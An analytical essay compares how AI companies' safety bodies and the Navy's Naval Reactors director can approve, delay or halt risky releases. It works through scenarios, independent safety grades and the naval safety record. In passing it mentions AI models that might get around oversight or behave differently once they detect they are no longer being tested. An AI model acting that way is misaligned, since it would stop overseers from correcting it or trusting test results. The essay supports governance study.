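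It is less dependable than one a licensing law would provide. A company doesn't know when the government will use it or what evidence would satisfy officials, and a court might decide that access to a model is not an export. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. OpenAI may have complied out of fear, or because it thought cooperating was the fastest way to a full release.

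In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set by statute. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to reverse a restriction. Rasser (2026) complained in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacked proportionate remedies and relied on blunt ones such as emergency export controls.

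### An official inside the state

The director of Naval Reactors is a government official who already controls the technology and can therefore stop a reactor's start-up without a letter under trade law. The director also knows the technology well. In the Fable dispute, the Commerce Secretary had the authority to stop the model but knew far less than Anthropic's staff about how it worked.

Government experts on AI also have weaker protection than the director. In November 2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that officials at a Commerce Department centre on advanced AI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is also less secure than the director's post, because a president can revoke the order at any time.

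As a state official, the director is also not subject to a check that AI companies face. The Commission can recall a model after the company's chief executive and safety official have both approved it. The civilian nuclear regulator can only advise the director, so if the director wrongly approves a reactor, someone higher in the government has to notice and step in.

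## How would the same safety dispute end under each arrangement?

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model before staff have finished testing its safeguards. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer could probably stop the release. OpenAI's staff advisers could not, but its board committee could if it acted in time. Google DeepMind's rules would probably delay the release, although outsiders would not know who had decided. The release would have needed the Deployment Safety Board's approval, but the board could have ruled on it only if someone asked it to. In the Navy, a ship with an unexplained reactor result would stay in port until the director of Naval Reactors was satisfied.

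Several of the company results change if the model is only for internal use, or if the chief executive replaces the person who objects.

### The six bodies compared

The letter in each cell shows the type of evidence. W means a written rule or official description, P means observed practice, and N means the answer is not public, sometimes because the published rules leave the question open. "Probably" after an N marks an inference.

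| Question | Naval Reactors director | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's SAG | OpenAI's SSC | Google DeepMind's RSC | Microsoft–OpenAI DSB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does it cover? | All naval reactors, from design to disposal (W) | "Relevant" development and deployment decisions (W) | Releases and some internal uses that may reach a new threshold (W) | Releases, and oversight of safety in development (W) | Research, projects and collaborations (W) | Deployments above an agreed threshold (W) |
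| Is its consent needed? | Yes, for a new reactor's first start-up (P) | Yes, with the chief executive's (W) | No (W) | Unclear: Delaware's terms do not clearly require it, but California's call for an approval right (W) | N | Yes (W) |
| Can it act alone? | Yes, and its monitors can stop unsafe work (P) | It can refuse approval, but has no stated power to halt work under way (W) | No (W) | Yes, it can halt a release (W) | N | N |
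| Who can overrule it? | N: the order does not settle this | N: probably the board | The chief executive or his designate (W) | N: probably the Foundation's board | N: probably Google executives | N: probably both chief executives together |
| Who can remove its members? | Two secretaries, if both agree (W) | N: probably the chief executive | The chief executive or his designate, by not reappointing them (W) | N: probably the Foundation's board | N: probably Google executives | N: probably each company for its own members |
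| Who learns of a disagreement? | The director can go directly to both secretaries (W) | The board and Trust must hear of approved Risk Reports, but not of refusals (W) | Staff can request a summary, and the SSC can demand reports (W) | N: its proceedings are confidential | N | OpenAI's directors found out about the Indian test by chance (P) |
| What if it is silent? | The first start-up waits (P) | The release waits, on a plain reading (W) | The chief executive can decide without it (W) | N: the release probably goes ahead | N | The release should wait (W), but in India it went ahead (P) |

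The DSB column describes the board as it was in 2023, since it has probably lapsed.

Eight of the ten company cells on overruling and removal are marked N. Overruling and removal matter most when a chief executive disagrees with a safety body, but the companies have published much more about how they review models than about who wins such a dispute.

### Three days before a release

A company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, a test suggests that the model could give a small team enough help with biological weapons to cross a capability threshold. Staff need two more weeks to test the filters meant to block requests for such help. The chief executive has read a summary, expects the filters to work and wants to keep the release date.

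Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for biological weapons. A hacking test would be harder to compare, because Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

At Anthropic, crossing the threshold would not by itself stop the release. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. To stop the release, the RSO would therefore have to refuse to approve the deployment.

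On the most natural reading of the policy, the release would then wait. The RSO and the chief executive could end the dispute by agreeing on a later date or a smaller release, or one of them could take it to the board. If the chief executive released the model anyway, staff could report a breach the same day. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but only about once a year.

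The RSO could also give in. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards described in its latest Risk Report or to track noteworthy departures and report them, usually in the next one. If the RSO agreed to a release with partly tested filters, the company might still comply with its policy, and outsiders might not read about the decision for months.

OpenAI would first check whether the model's score on an automated test exceeded its "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. If it did, the question would go to the SAG, which weighs all the evidence. The person responsible for biological risk would probably bring the result to the group, since OpenAI now has different people in charge of biological and cyber risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

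Three days is little time for a committee, but OpenAI has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the SAG's chair also works with leadership on an immediate response. The SAG could ask for more testing or an independent expert's opinion. It could recommend the release only if it was confident that the safeguards were sufficient, and it would be hard to be confident with two weeks of tests still to run.

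Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could still release the model on Thursday, but he would have to conclude either that the model had not reached the threshold or that the existing evidence about the filters was good enough. The first conclusion would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's past practice. In its second framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so he would need an explanation that outside experts could read.

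The SSC could then stop him. Its chair receives the same information as the company's directors, so the committee might hear about the test by Tuesday. If it halted the release, the dispute would end there unless the Foundation's board intervened. But if the members spent the three days asking for more information, the model would probably be released. If OpenAI has signed the contract that California's memorandum calls for, however, the release would need the committee's approval, so the deadline would help the committee instead.

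A European release would also involve the directors of OpenAI Ireland, which is legally responsible for the company's most capable models in the EU. The directors oversee the models' systemic risks there, but OpenAI's framework does not give them an explicit veto.

At Google DeepMind, the outcome depends largely on how staff classify the result. A model reaches the critical level for biological weapons if it gives attackers with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, and one test would rarely prove that. If the model has crossed only the alert threshold, the response plan may include changing that threshold, provided staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. If they also place the model below the lower, tracked level, the framework treats its risk as acceptable.

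If the model has reached the critical level, the release must wait until the unnamed "governance function" accepts a safety case. The function would have good reason to refuse, because two weeks of tests are missing. The Responsibility and Safety Council could object too, but it is unclear whether that would delay the release. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google's AI work, or Sundar Pichai above him would probably end the dispute. The most likely compromise is to give the model to a few trusted testers on Thursday and to everyone else later.

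According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), forums other than the Launch Review forum examine launches of applications built on its models. Even after the Launch Review forum has approved the model, a product such as Gmail might therefore get it later than developers do.

Under the DSB's rules as OpenAI described them, neither company could have deployed a model above the threshold on Thursday, in ChatGPT or in Bing, without the board's approval. Staff would have had to send the board a file that included what they knew about the filters. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could presumably have overruled the board together. But if OpenAI's staff had decided that one test did not put the model above the threshold, the board might never have received the file.

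### An unexplained result before sea trials

In the naval version, a new submarine is due to begin sea trials on Thursday. On Monday, a pressure reading in a reactor test differs from the predicted value and nobody can explain it. Fleet commanders have planned around the submarine and want it on time.

The people at the shipyard would act first. The laboratory's representative on the Joint Test Group could delay the trial without the other members' agreement. The laboratory would then study the reading and send headquarters a recommendation. If the engineers at headquarters disagreed with it, the director would hear both sides and decide.

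Directors of Naval Reactors often lead sea trials themselves, so they usually have a strong personal reason to settle safety disputes correctly. No company rule gives a chief executive a comparable stake in the safety of a release.

If the director refuses, the submarine stays in port. The fleet can complain to the Chief of Naval Operations, who can question the director but may lack the authority to order the trial. Both secretaries would have to act to replace the director, and the laboratory would probably have explained the reading before they found a qualified successor. So the director would normally end the dispute by accepting an explanation or ordering a repair.

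In both cases, the deadline arrives before the evidence is complete. At the shipyard, a potentially unsafe condition is enough to stop the test, without proof that the reactor is dangerous. OpenAI's rules set a similar standard for the SAG, which should recommend a release only when it is confident in the safeguards. The difference is that Altman can reject the SAG's recommendation.

### Changing one fact at a time

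The table starts from the same disputes and changes one fact in each column. For the Navy, a land-based prototype stands in for an internal model, and a test already under way stands in for a training run.

| Body | The model is only for internal use | Training is still under way | The body is divided | The chief executive replaces the objector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval Reactors director | No change | A monitor can stop the test at once | The shipyard group cannot proceed, and the director settles disputes at headquarters | Needs two secretaries and a qualified successor |
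| Anthropic's RSO | Approval probably still needed | May claim a say, but has no stated power to stop the run | One person holds the post | The release goes ahead if the successor approves |
| OpenAI's SAG | Reviews only some systems, and still only advises | Reviews only some models, and still only advises | The chair decides what to recommend | No change, since the chief executive could already proceed |
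| OpenAI's SSC | Its power may not apply | Its power may not apply | A tie probably lets the release proceed | He cannot remove members by himself |
| Google DeepMind's RSC | The governance function need not accept the safeguards against weapons misuse | The function need not accept the safeguards | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft–OpenAI DSB | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not public | Not public |

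Internal use makes the clearest difference at Google DeepMind. The company thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with staff who might use a model to make weapons, so nobody has to approve the filters before employees start using it.

If testing instead showed that the model could recognise its situation and get around basic oversight, the governance function would have to accept the risk before any high-risk internal use. Google DeepMind might also start monitoring the model's written reasoning.

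OpenAI's second framework covers internal use only when a model might circumvent the company's oversight. By November 2026, OpenAI was listing alignment tests and close monitoring as its safeguards for internal deployment. These would be of limited help with a biology test. Anthropic's RSO is in a better position because the policy does not limit the RSO's approval of "deployment" decisions to public releases.

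None of the company bodies has a clear right to stop a training run. Under OpenAI's framework, training could continue after a High result in biology, and Google DeepMind requires no safety case during training. In September 2026 OpenAI described full safety cases for training as an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

Companies have stopped or delayed training anyway, including OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. Such decisions are also expensive. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and the managers who would have to absorb that overhead often decide how much monitoring a run needs.

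When members disagree, the voting rule can matter more than the members' opinions. The shipyard's test group has members from four organisations, and the SSC had four members when OpenAI rebuilt it in 2024. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of objecting, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to stop the work, as at the shipyard, the chance of a stop is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

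If at least three of the four must vote to halt, as the SSC presumably requires, the chance is

4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 8%

In practice the members would hear the same briefing, so their doubts would not be independent and the gap between the two rules would be smaller. But a committee that needs a majority to stop a release will still stop far fewer releases than a group that must be unanimous to proceed. Some of the extra stops under the unanimity rule would be false alarms, which delay a shipyard by a few days but might make an AI company lose its lead.

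Replacing the objector changes the result most at Anthropic. The release was waiting for the RSO's approval, and a successor could give it before Thursday. A dismissed RSO could still raise safety concerns publicly, because Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop former employees from doing so. That promise and California's whistleblower protections would help the former RSO, but neither would stop the release.

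Altman would gain nothing by replacing an SAG member, since he could already ignore the group. The SSC would be harder for him to deal with, because he would need enough votes on the Foundation's board to change the committee's membership.

### How independent reviewers grade the companies

The most detailed independent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The evidence covered the period up to 3 June 2026.

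The table shows the Future of Life Institute's overall grades and four of its area grades for the companies whose safety bodies are compared here. The institute did not grade Microsoft.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall, with score out of 4.3 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
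| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

Anthropic scored just below the 2.7 needed for a B−, and OpenAI scored just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. OpenAI's drop to a C may therefore reflect a small change in its score.

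The reviewers largely agree with the comparison above about the companies' decision rules. They want OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the SAG, which would delay Thursday's release in the worked case. They also want OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely. They recommend that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer, because they could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's leaders.

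frontierrisk reached a similar view of Google DeepMind's framework, finding that it still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The grades are harder to reconcile with the worked case. OpenAI's governance grade is a full letter below Anthropic's, even though OpenAI's board committee has the clearest power of any company body to halt a release. One reason is that the index grades a whole company, including its whistleblower protections, while the worked case covers a single decision. The reviewers may also have given little credit to a power that nobody outside OpenAI has seen the committee use. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so the exact reasons are unknown.

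Google DeepMind's framework also got a lower grade than OpenAI's, although DeepMind's rules would delay a model at the critical level and OpenAI's would let Altman proceed. The reviewers considered more than the approval rule, including whether the thresholds were measurable. An approval rule is less useful if nobody outside the company knows who applies it.

Most of the evidence for the index was public, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five of the nine companies also answered the institute's survey. The reviewers, like everyone else outside the company, could therefore have missed a confidential veto at Google DeepMind.

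The reviewers criticized Anthropic for retreating from its promise to pause. They wanted the company to reverse the change, which would give the RSO a firm rule to cite on Monday. Anthropic's pauses in November did not depend on such a rule. Those pauses, like OpenAI's in August and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, came after the index's cut-off date. Counting them might have raised both companies' grades, but it would not have answered the reviewers' complaint about the lack of binding promises, because management could apparently have chosen otherwise.

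## Does the director's authority explain the Naval Reactors safety record, and would it suit AI?

The director's authority probably helps keep naval reactors safe, but nobody can measure how much of the safety record it explains. Naval Reactors also has thorough training, cautious designs and steady funding, and Hyman Rickover built most of these at the same time. An AI company could copy some of the director's powers to approve and stop work, but the circumstances that make those powers effective, such as a protected eight-year term and no product to sell, would be much harder to copy.

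### What counts as a reactor accident

American ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to Houston (2026) in *Access anywhere, anytime*. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program counted over 7,600 reactor-years up to December 2024, a reactor-year being one reactor in service for one year. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, an undated local story in The Canadian Record, gives a later figure of more than 7,700 and seems to use the Navy's standard wording.

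People often say there has never been a reactor accident, but the exact claim varies. Hruby called the record "near flawless" in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) says only that no reactor accident has led to loss of life at sea.

The most precise official statement is in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026). It reports that no radiation incident in the programme has ever met the Department of Energy's test for appointing an accident investigation board. The test is an external dose of 10 rem or more to one person, twice a worker's legal limit for a year. Nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

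This test measures harm to people, so it could miss serious damage to a reactor. The worst accident at an American civilian power station, at Three Mile Island in 1979, melted part of the core. It would not count under the dose test alone, because the most exposed workers received about 3 to 4 rem, according to the presidential commission on the accident.

A hidden naval accident on that scale is still unlikely, because a damaged core can release radioactive material that is easy to detect. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the Navy took 1,306 samples of harbour sediment in 2025 and found no detectable cobalt-60, the main radioactive substance it looks for. States also take samples, and their results have agreed with the Navy's, as have those of the Environmental Protection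 Agency's most recent harbour surveys, published in 2005.

Most of the counts of safety incidents come from Naval Reactors itself. The Navy has repeatedly widened its definition of an "incident" to include more minor mistakes. This is a sensible way to find problems early, but it means that outsiders couldn't tell whether minor mistakes have become more common, even if the Navy published its counts of smaller events.

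The Navy also chooses which injury claims to count. Its running table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury, of which 73 succeeded. Since 2023 the table has excluded new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which granted 128 in 2025 alone. The Navy considers all of those awards unjustified, and it may well be right, since 89% of the lifetime doses were below 1 rem. It discloses the exclusion in a footnote, but someone who read only the table would miss most of the successful claims.

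Outside reviewers have generally supported the Navy's figures, though the two reviews described here are more than thirty years old. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined Portsmouth Naval Shipyard and judged unreported accidents there extremely unlikely. In 1991 Congress's auditors concluded that the programme's laboratories were measuring and reporting exposures accurately.

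The safety record also leaves out ordinary pollution. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports that Naval Reactors has identified contaminated soil where hazardous substances spilled in the past.

### The loss of Thresher and Scorpion

Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, killing 228 people. USS *Thresher* sank off New England in April 1963, and USS *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968. Naval Reactors counts both as ship losses rather than reactor accidents.

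The environmental evidence supports this. Survey teams returned to the wrecks several times up to 1998 and found no sign that radioactive material had escaped from the fuel. The sediment did contain traces of cobalt-60 from the cooling systems, at less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity there. Mueller and colleagues do not discuss why the submarines sank.

A Navy court of inquiry thought that a pipe had probably burst in *Thresher*'s engine room and flooded it, causing electrical faults that shut down the reactor. The crew lost propulsion and could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Under the procedures of the time, a crew whose reactor had shut down also closed off the steam supply, which protected the plant but left the submarine without its main source of power. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could recover more quickly.

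If the older procedure took away the crew's last chance to surface, Naval Reactors shares responsibility for the loss, even though the reactor itself remained safe. Investigators could not establish with confidence that it did. The possibility still shows a weakness in giving one official authority over one hazard, because the safest action for the reactor may be dangerous for the ship.

### What NASA and the Columbia investigators credited

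NASA began studying the Navy's safety practices in August 2002, about six months before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth. The first volume of the study, called the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, was finished in December 2002 and covered SUBSAFE, the flooding-prevention programme that the Navy created after *Thresher* sank. The second volume, from July 2003, covered Naval Reactors.

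NASA credited the safety record to how Naval Reactors handles dissent and protects safety decisions from budget and schedule pressure. NASA's team was looking for practices to borrow, and did not try to find out whether Naval Reactors would have been less safe without any one of them.

To understand why NASA's safety system had failed, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. The board praised Naval Reactors for reporting problems quickly through several channels, insisting on hearing minority opinions, and requiring written recommendations that other experts had reviewed. It was also impressed by the organization's training, which had taught more than 5,000 people since 1996 about the loss of *Challenger*, NASA's previous shuttle disaster.

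The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had close ties to Naval Reactors, which it praised. Its executive secretary, Theron Bradley, had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002. At least five members of the board's analysis and support team also came from the programme.

Even so, the board did not recommend that NASA appoint an equivalent of the director. According to the summary that Spaceflight Now published, the board wanted an independent technical authority, with complete control over the shuttle's requirements and any exceptions to them, and a separate safety organisation. Unlike the director, who is responsible for both schedule and cost, the technical authority was to have no responsibility for either.

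The board's proposal was closer to SUBSAFE, which divides authority among three groups. A programme manager runs the work, technical experts set the requirements, and a separate office checks compliance. Sullivan (2003), the admiral in charge of the technical requirements, told a House committee that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It had lost only one since SUBSAFE began, *Scorpion*, which the programme had not certified.

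SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* describes the same hearing, at which Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director of Naval Reactors, argued for making safety part of everyone's job instead of giving it to a separate department. The committee heard from two admirals with opposite ways of organising safety on the same submarines, and both could point to a very good record. SUBSAFE is good evidence that safety does not always require a single official in charge of everything, although keeping water out of a hull is a simpler problem than controlling a reactor.

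A written right to stop work can mean little. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found a "silent safety" system whose staff lacked resources, independence and authority. A monitor at a naval shipyard has a similar written right, but also has a director who will support the decision to stop work.

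### Why the causes are hard to separate

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program attributes its success to strong central technical leadership, thorough training, and caution in design and operation. It also stresses that individuals must accept responsibility for what they do. These explanations overlap because the director's authority affects most of the others.

| Possible cause | What Naval Reactors does | How far it depends on the director |
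| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | One official decides most technical matters from design to disposal | Completely |
| Training | Operators spend 24 weeks at nuclear power school, then 24 more in classes and on a working reactor | The director sets the standards, but another body could |
| Conservative design | Small, stable reactors that can handle sudden changes without immediate action by the crew | The director approves designs, but engineers could adopt the same type elsewhere |
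| Stable funding | Technical plans that cover seven years, according to a White House review | Mostly on Congress |
| Selection of staff | Interviews for every officer, and long careers at headquarters and the laboratories | The director chooses the officers, but contractors run the laboratories |

The order that protects the director's powers cannot explain the whole safety record, because it took effect in 1982, after nuclear-powered ships had operated for 27 years without a known reactor accident. Rickover had similar control during those years, but much of it came from his expertise and his support in Congress. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, his real authority exceeded his formal authority. This suggests that an AI company could not reproduce the record just by writing the director's powers into its safety framework.

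The record is also too short to prove as much as people sometimes assume. Suppose serious accidents happen independently at a constant rate *λ* per reactor-year. The probability of having none in *T* reactor-years is

*P* = e^(−*λT*)

If *T* is 7,600, a rate of one serious accident every 2,500 reactor-years would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing none. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean a serious accident about every 26 years. The true rate is probably much lower, but the lack of accidents is not enough to show that.

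American civilian power stations have had one major accident, Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, Naval Reactors would have had about a 22% chance of completing 7,600 reactor-years without a major accident, so luck could explain the difference between the two records. The comparison is rough because naval reactors are much smaller and often sit in port.

Nobody has run a controlled experiment in which two organisations have the same reactors, crews and budgets but only one has a powerful director. The obvious comparisons involve several differences at once. A small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961, killing three men, but it had a different design as well as different managers. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 in the same year, but its designs, workmanship and training all differed from the American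 ones.

Britain may offer the most useful comparison because its first nuclear submarine had an American reactor and its later reactors developed from American technology. It has no official with the director's full range of duties, and it now has a separate nuclear safety regulator inside its defence ministry. Its navy has had no known fatal reactor accident either. This supports design and training as explanations for the American record, although Britain has operated far fewer reactors.

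The director's authority could still be an important indirect cause of safety. A director who can hold up a ship can also insist on another month of training or reject a cheap component, and may make such decisions for decades before anyone can tell that one prevented an accident. On this view, the authority works mainly by protecting the other causes of safety from deadline pressure. This explanation is plausible and fits what NASA observed, but it would be very hard to test.

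### Rickover's critics

Rickover's strongest critics generally accepted that his reactors were safe. They objected to the effect of his power on the rest of the Navy, because an official with authority over reactors had gained a large say over the whole fleet. Elmo Zumwalt, the Navy's senior officer in the early 1970s, wanted a larger number of cheaper ships with conventional engines, and found that Rickover could use his friends in Congress to press for expensive nuclear ones.

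Others accused Rickover of resisting new designs. The second American nuclear submarine, USS *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid metal. The reactor worked at sea until the first refuelling, but Naval Reactors decided that pressurised water was better, and every American nuclear warship since has used it. Critics could reasonably worry that one organisation's preference had ruled out alternatives for seventy years, and that nobody else in the Navy could try them.

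His defenders can answer that the programme kept improving the type of reactor it had chosen. It has built 33 different core designs, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*. The first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and current ones last more than a million. USS *Narwhal* could cool its reactor without pumps at lower speeds because warm water rises, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The Soviet navy continued with liquid metal, and nine men died after an accident on one such submarine, K-27, in 1968. These are good answers on safety but weaker ones on openness to new ideas, because all 33 designs are pressurised-water cores.

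The programme's dependence on one man was a more serious problem. In July 1981 Rickover, then 81, directed a manoeuvring test during the sea trials of USS *La Jolla*. The submarine briefly went out of control and sank deeper than planned, and the Navy largely blamed him. A director who leads sea trials has a personal stake in their safety, but his own mistakes can also endanger the crew.

In 1985, after Rickover had retired, the Navy Secretary censured him for accepting about $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, a submarine builder whose work he had supervised. Rickover replied that the gifts had never influenced his decisions. He had fought the company bitterly over its costs, so he may have been telling the truth. But few people in the Navy were in a position to question him while he was in office.

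The strongest evidence that the safety record did not depend on Rickover himself is that it has continued under all seven of his successors. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* credits the record to an institution with both technical competence and authority. The programme also coped when John Richardson left in 2015, three years into his eight-year term, to become the Navy's senior officer. By then it had thousands of engineers who knew how to do the work, which a new AI safety office would not have.

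### Should the person who builds also answer for safety?

The director leads reactor design and is responsible for reactor safety, whereas most AI safety bodies review a model that other people have decided to build.

Making one person responsible for both development and safety brings safety into decisions that a separate reviewer would see too late. An engineer can easily change a reactor's shape on paper, but not after a shipyard has installed it. Similarly, an AI developer can choose training data or rewards that make a model easier to control, while a committee that receives the finished model can only ask for better filters. Combining the two duties also prevents people from passing the blame. Rickover thought that if you could not point to the person responsible when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible.

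One reason to separate the duties is that someone who has spent two years on a project wants it to succeed, and may honestly interpret a doubtful test result in its favour. Congress accepted a version of this argument in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. It gave regulation to a new body but left Naval Reactors' two duties together.

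A powerful director may also speed up a dangerous technology. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* praises Rickover partly for taking nuclear power from an idea to a working submarine in under eight years, and argues that the Navy needs an office accountable for putting AI into combat systems. An AI official with Rickover's drive might make the systems safer, but would probably also get them into use sooner.

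AI companies already have people who combine the two duties, such as OpenAI's chief executive and the chief science officer whom Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer. They lack the director's protection from commercial pressure and dismissal. Simply giving a company's head of research the final word on safety would copy the most dangerous part of the Naval Reactors model without the conditions that have made it work.

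A company that cannot provide those conditions would do better with SUBSAFE's division of authority. The research team would build safety in from the start, and a separate official with a secure position would have to agree before training or release. This would cause more arguments than a single director would, and some delays would prove unnecessary.

### Would the model survive outside the Navy?

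Many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern international inspectors. In 2023, for example, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House responded to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency by arguing that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. Relying on an official inside the organisation that develops the technology raises different problems.

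AI hazards are harder to specify than reactor hazards. Engineers can calculate how hot a core will get and compare the result with a gauge. Naval Reactors can treat any departure from a written procedure as a deficiency because it has good reason to trust the procedure, but nobody can yet write a procedure for training a safe AI model that deserves the same trust.

The best reply is that Rickover also started with a technology that did not exist. His engineers had to develop new materials, and they built full-sized prototypes on land before sending a reactor to sea. But an AI model may behave differently once it recognises that it is no longer in a test, whereas a prototype reactor behaves like the one in the ship. A right to stop work, however, does not require a complete theory of what could go wrong, since the shipyard rules let people halt a test that is only potentially unsafe. The objection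 is a strong reason not to copy the Navy's technical standards, but a much weaker reason not to copy its right to stop work.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. Naval Reactors has no American rival that could supply the Navy with a riskier reactor sooner. An AI company's safety official will know that waiting may lose the company customers and researchers to a competitor that does not wait. Defenders of the Naval Reactors model can point out that Rickover also faced a rival. The Soviet navy built some faster and deeper-diving submarines, and he still refused to copy their reactors. However, the Navy could not go bankrupt, and Congress kept paying for the slower submarines.

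One way to remove the competition is to have a single developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for such a project, including board-approved limits on the authority of AI systems, and oversight that increases as AI speeds up research. A central project could give its safety director a position much like Houston's. But it would still compete with other countries, and would concentrate far more power in one organisation than Naval Reactors has ever had.

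The director has never had to deal with someone copying a reactor. The heavy components of a naval reactor take four to eight years to make, so nobody can duplicate one quickly and in secret. A thief can copy a model's weights in much less time and run them on any suitable computers, where the original company's safety official has no authority. The official therefore needs to use that authority earlier. The director must approve a reactor before it first starts, and a safety official who must likewise approve the security of the weights before training starts can prevent some thefts. No official can do much about a similar model that another developer has already released.

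The Navy is also both owner and customer. It pays for the reactors, decides how to use them, and puts its own crews beside them, so it would suffer much of the harm from an accident. An AI company sells to strangers and may never meet the people its model harms. The government could recreate part of the Navy's position through its own purchases. RAND, the American research institute, describes several ways to improve AI security, including a programme in which the government would authorise AI developers for federal use. An official in charge of that programme could stop agencies from buying a model, but the company could still sell it to everyone else.

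The director's model fits best where the state builds or operates the AI system. The War on the Rocks article is about such a case, since the Navy would own the combat systems and its sailors would depend on them. A naval AI director could have a fixed term, control the training of operators and refuse to let a ship sail with a system that had failed its tests. At a private company, a contract or a law would have to protect the director's position, because the chief executive could otherwise take it away.
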